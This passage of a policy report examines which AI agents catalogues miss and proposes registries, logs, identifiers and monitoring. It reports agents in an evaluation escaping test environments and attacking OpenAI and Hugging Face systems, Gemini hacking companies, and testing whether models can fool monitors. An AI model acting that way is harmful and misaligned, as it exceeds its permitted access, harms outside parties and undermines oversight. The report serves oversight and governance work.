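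Evidence from existing registers suggests that the duty to register will achieve little unless somebody checks the entries. Checking need not be expensive. If one entry in ten were wrong, an auditor who examined 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. A penalty for false entries, like those some laws already have for safety statements, would then help deter them. To find unregistered systems, the auditor would need other sources, such as purchase records or the accounts through which agents connect to government software.

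## Which agents do catalogues miss?

A catalogue of public products leaves out many of the agents now in use. The 2025 AI Agent Index omits at least five groups of agents, and the people who know about these agents often have no reason to disclose them.

| Missing agents | Why the Index has no entry for them | Who knows they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Used inside AI companies | It covers only products open to the public | The company |
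| Under test | It excludes company-internal products and limited pre-releases | The developer and any outside testers |
| Specialised products | It covers only agents that can do general tasks | The seller, its customers and anyone who looks |
| Built by customers on a platform | The whole platform gets one entry | The customer and, in part, the platform |
| Open-source agents on private machines | An entry can describe the software but not each installation | The owner |

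Specialised agents would be the easiest to add, because they have websites, manuals and prices. Staufer and colleagues suggest that future work could cover them. The main obstacle is the effort of researching each one. Some of the Index's questions would also have to change. For example, a law firm that buys an agent to draft court filings needs to know how often the agent invents precedents, and the Index has no field for that.

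Agents that customers build are far more numerous and much harder to find. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents, or about 1,240, said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. By comparison, the Index has 13 entries for enterprise platforms. Those entries describe what a platform allows, but not what a particular bank has built on it.

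OpenClaw shows how hard it is to catalogue open-source agents that people run on their own machines. It drew wide attention in early 2026, after the Index's cut-off, so Staufer and colleagues mention it only in passing. The news reports they cite suggest how quickly a catalogue entry could have gone out of date. By 2 February the agent had been renamed twice, having earlier been called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and within another week there were reports of add-ons for it, called "skills", that spread malware.

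A later edition could describe the OpenClaw software, but each owner can set it up very differently. One might let it read a calendar, while another gives it a bank login and several add-ons written by strangers. The fields on permissions and approval would describe defaults that any owner can change, and the software's developers may never learn that a particular installation exists.

### Inside AI companies

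*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first. Researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company, so the company gains a great deal by automating their work. A company that does this before its rivals can pull further ahead, and may then release less to the public so that competitors learn less.

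If developers use their most capable agents internally before selling them, and hold them back for long, a catalogue of public products will become a worse guide to those agents as they improve. Internal use before sale seems likely, since a developer has to run a model before it can sell it. It is less certain that companies will hold back their best systems for long, because they also need revenue from customers.

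Internal agents can also be riskier than public ones built on the same model. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Such an agent may be able to change the company's code or start training a new model, and employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions.

The Index can list a product without recording how its developer uses it internally. Its entry for Claude Code describes the version customers get, but Kwon and Casper point out that a company like Anthropic can connect the agent to its private code and infrastructure. Stix and colleagues' definition of internal deployment would exclude Anthropic's own use of Claude Code because the product is also on sale. The definition in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock,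 Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or preparing training data, even if outsiders can also use it. This definition is better for a catalogue because much of the added risk comes from what the agent can access.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a company would state how long its agents run without a person steering them, what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested a model's ability to fool the monitoring software.

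Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such disclosures could alert rivals to a new model long before its release, and that rivals might speed up their own work if they saw a company moving much of its computing power to internal use. They would therefore limit public disclosure to summaries, sometimes after a delay, and give the details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality. These limits can't protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it finds, as they accept, but that risk is a poor reason to keep the regulator uninformed.

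### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that existed only inside the company. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

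Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) publicly linked the attack to its own model evaluation on 21 July. Two longer accounts followed on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's was 37 pages long, and the one by METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, was 91 pages. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

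That limit matters because some of the most important events happened earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's own report for information about these events.

None of OpenAI's five entries in the Index describes the model behind the attack. An entry for that model would not have stopped the attack, but a record naming the test's operator and a contact could have helped Hugging Face. Such a record may need to name both the model's developer and the organisation running the test. For example, an outside laboratory was running the test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

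### Which laws require reports on internal use?

Three American states and the EU now have rules that reach some internal agents. They require reports about risk rather than lists of agents.

| Law | What it requires on internal use | Who receives it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
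| New York's RAISE Act | A similar summary, normally every three months | The Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | A framework that covers internal use, and a yearly outside audit of compliance | The public, with redactions to the audit report | January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, with a detailed report once a model goes on the market | The AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |

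California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law) lets a developer replace the three-month reporting interval with another "reasonable schedule" of its own, but in New York the developer needs the department's agreement. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, suggests that companies consider asking to report less often.

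Neither state's law requires the developer to hand over the test results behind its summary, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summary. They also point out that developers must review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. An agent could move from experiment to daily work without anyone deciding that its use had become extensive.

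Illinois requires developers' frameworks to address the risks of internal use, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*. Neither DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nor Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a regular summary like California's among the requirements. But an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer complies with the law. A state that combined California's summaries with Illinois' auditor would be much more likely to notice an omission.

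All three states apply these duties only to large developers of the most advanced models, so a company like HubSpot would not have to report on agents it runs internally. The summaries are also confidential in California and New York, so an official might have learned about OpenAI's tests in July from them, but Hugging Face would not have.

Incident reports leave a similar gap. Under the Californian rule published by CounselStack, a report must state whether a critical safety incident involved internal use. But the states define such incidents narrowly. Fischer and Presta note that the EU's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, because it caused no death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

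Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026. That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would require outside evaluators to examine AI laboratories periodically. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would also override certain state laws, such as California's. California officials could then lose the internal-use summaries they now receive, unless the bill included an equivalent requirement.

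### How many agents is one agent?

The 1,200 agents in METR's test were running copies of several OpenAI models, whereas an agent in the Index is a product. The two counts therefore aren't comparable, although METR's is 40 times the number of agents in the Index.

Suppose a company sells one bookkeeping agent to 300 businesses and releases 24 new versions of it a year. Each customer sets up the agent twice, once to pay suppliers and once to chase late payments, with different permissions for each. At the end of the month, ten copies of each set-up run at the same time.

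| What counts as one record | Number of records | What a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | Which company is responsible |
| Version | 24 in a year | Whether a safety test applies to the current software |
| Configuration | 600 | What the agent can read and change at a particular business |
| Running copy | 6,000 at the busiest time | Which copy paid the wrong supplier |

All four totals are correct. A buyer choosing between products needs only the first two kinds of record. An investigator tracing a wrong payment needs all four, because the fault could lie in the product's design, a recent update, the customer's settings or something one copy of the agent read. Keeping a record for every combination of version and configuration would bring the total to 14,400 records in a year, most of them nearly identical.

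Internal systems are even harder to count. Kwon and Casper describe how one assessed system can split into several variants that then develop separately. Anthropic's September 2026 figure for one internal platform was about 30,000 agents running at once. Giving each agent its own entry with the Index's 45 fields would require 1.35 million fields, a thousand times as many as in the whole 2025 edition.

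A catalogue can record shared facts once instead of repeating them for 30,000 running copies. The product's record can hold the developer's name, a version record the base model, and a configuration record the permissions. Each running copy then needs little more than a number, a start time and a link to its configuration. This would also let the company that knows each fact keep it up to date. Anyone publishing totals would still need to state the unit being counted, because otherwise a company could appear to have halved its agents by merging two configurations.

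### Identifiers, logs and monitoring

Researchers have proposed several kinds of records to complement product catalogues. Each covers different agents that the catalogues miss, but the people who most want to hide an agent can often keep it out of these records.

| Remedy | Missing agents it could reach | Cost in privacy | Who could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Customer-built, specialised and self-hosted agents that deal with outsiders | Websites could link an agent's visits to one person | Owners who remove the identifier or copy another agent's |
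| Activity logs | Internal, test and customer-built agents | Logs can contain private messages and files | Owners who delete or alter their logs |
| Real-time monitoring | Internal, test and hosted agents | A company can watch people's work as it happens | People who run a downloaded model on their own hardware |
| Model registries | Models inside AI companies, including those under test | Little personal data, but many trade secrets | Developers that don't declare a model or stay below the threshold |
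| Company inventories | Customer-built and specialised agents, and open-source agents that staff use at work | Employers learn what staff delegate to agents | Staff who use personal accounts or computers |

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual running systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). The paper compares these identifiers to aircraft records, which identify a particular Boeing 747 and also give access to information about other aircraft of the same type. If an agent placed a strange order for 500 pairs of shoes, the online shop could use the agent's identifier to learn which company deployed it and whom to ask to stop it. ChatGPT Agent's signed requests already provide some of this information.

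An identifier does not have to reveal the user's name. The agent could use a new number for each session, and the deployer could keep a record of which user each number belongs to for investigators. This would make it harder for two shops to compare a customer's visits, although the deployer would still know about both.

The Hugging Face case shows the limits of identifiers, since an agent breaking into a system has no reason to present one. A site could refuse sensitive actions to any agent without an identifier, but it would first have to tell such agents from people, and some agents already look like ordinary browsers. The scheme therefore works best where visitors already have to prove who they are, such as at a bank or on a company's internal network.

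*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) covers identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, and monitoring might let someone intervene before the damage is done.

METR could count the messages exchanged in July because a record of them survived. But keeping everything is expensive, as OpenAI's 50-petabyte review suggests, and would be intrusive when agents read people's email. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a list of actions, with the time and the tool used, for much longer than the content of the messages. The agent should have no permission to change either record.

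Monitoring works only if someone responds to the warnings, and OpenAI failed to respond to them before the breach. The monitoring software can also have weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An outside test like this is more informative than a statement that monitoring exists.

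Self-hosted agents are the hardest to monitor. If an agent on someone's laptop uses a model over the internet, the model's supplier can see the requests and may notice an attack. The owner can avoid this by running a downloaded model. Chan and his colleagues consider whether companies that supply computing power or other services could help in such cases, and discuss the effects on privacy and the concentration of power. Requiring large cloud companies to watch their customers would show them in detail what many people and rival businesses do with their agents. Finding a few more harmless assistants does not seem to justify this, though a supplier should be able to act on clear signs of an attack.

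### Model registries and company inventories

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), Elliot McKernon and colleagues propose national registries of the most advanced models. Developers would give the government information such as a model's size, its design, and the computing power and data used to train it. If developers had to register models before using them internally, a national registry could have included the research model behind the July attack, but New York's register of developers would not.

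Officials would learn from a registry that a model existed, but not that 1,200 copies of it were running with particular tools. The registry should therefore include planned internal uses and a contact who can stop them. Stix and colleagues similarly suggest that a company complete a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies. The threshold for registration would be difficult to set, because a low one would burden small developers and a high one would miss smaller models that become capable agents when given the right tools.

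Companies that use agents could keep their own inventories. For each agent configuration, an inventory would list the person responsible, the purpose, the base model, the permissions and how to stop the agent. The company could keep the inventory private and show it to an auditor, or to a regulator after an incident.

Asking managers is unlikely to find every agent, because an employee can build one in an afternoon without telling anyone. Suppose a hospital's managers report 12 agents, but its sign-in records show 19 programs using staff accounts to read or change files. If all 12 are among the 19, the hospital has seven more programs to investigate, some of which may be agents. To limit surveillance, the hospital could check only work accounts and record what each program can access, without reading what staff ask it to do.

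An inventory would still miss a nurse's copy of OpenClaw on a home computer unless the agent signed in to a hospital account. There is no good reason to record the agent if it only sorts the nurse's holiday photographs, but the hospital has a reason to know about it once it can open patients' files.
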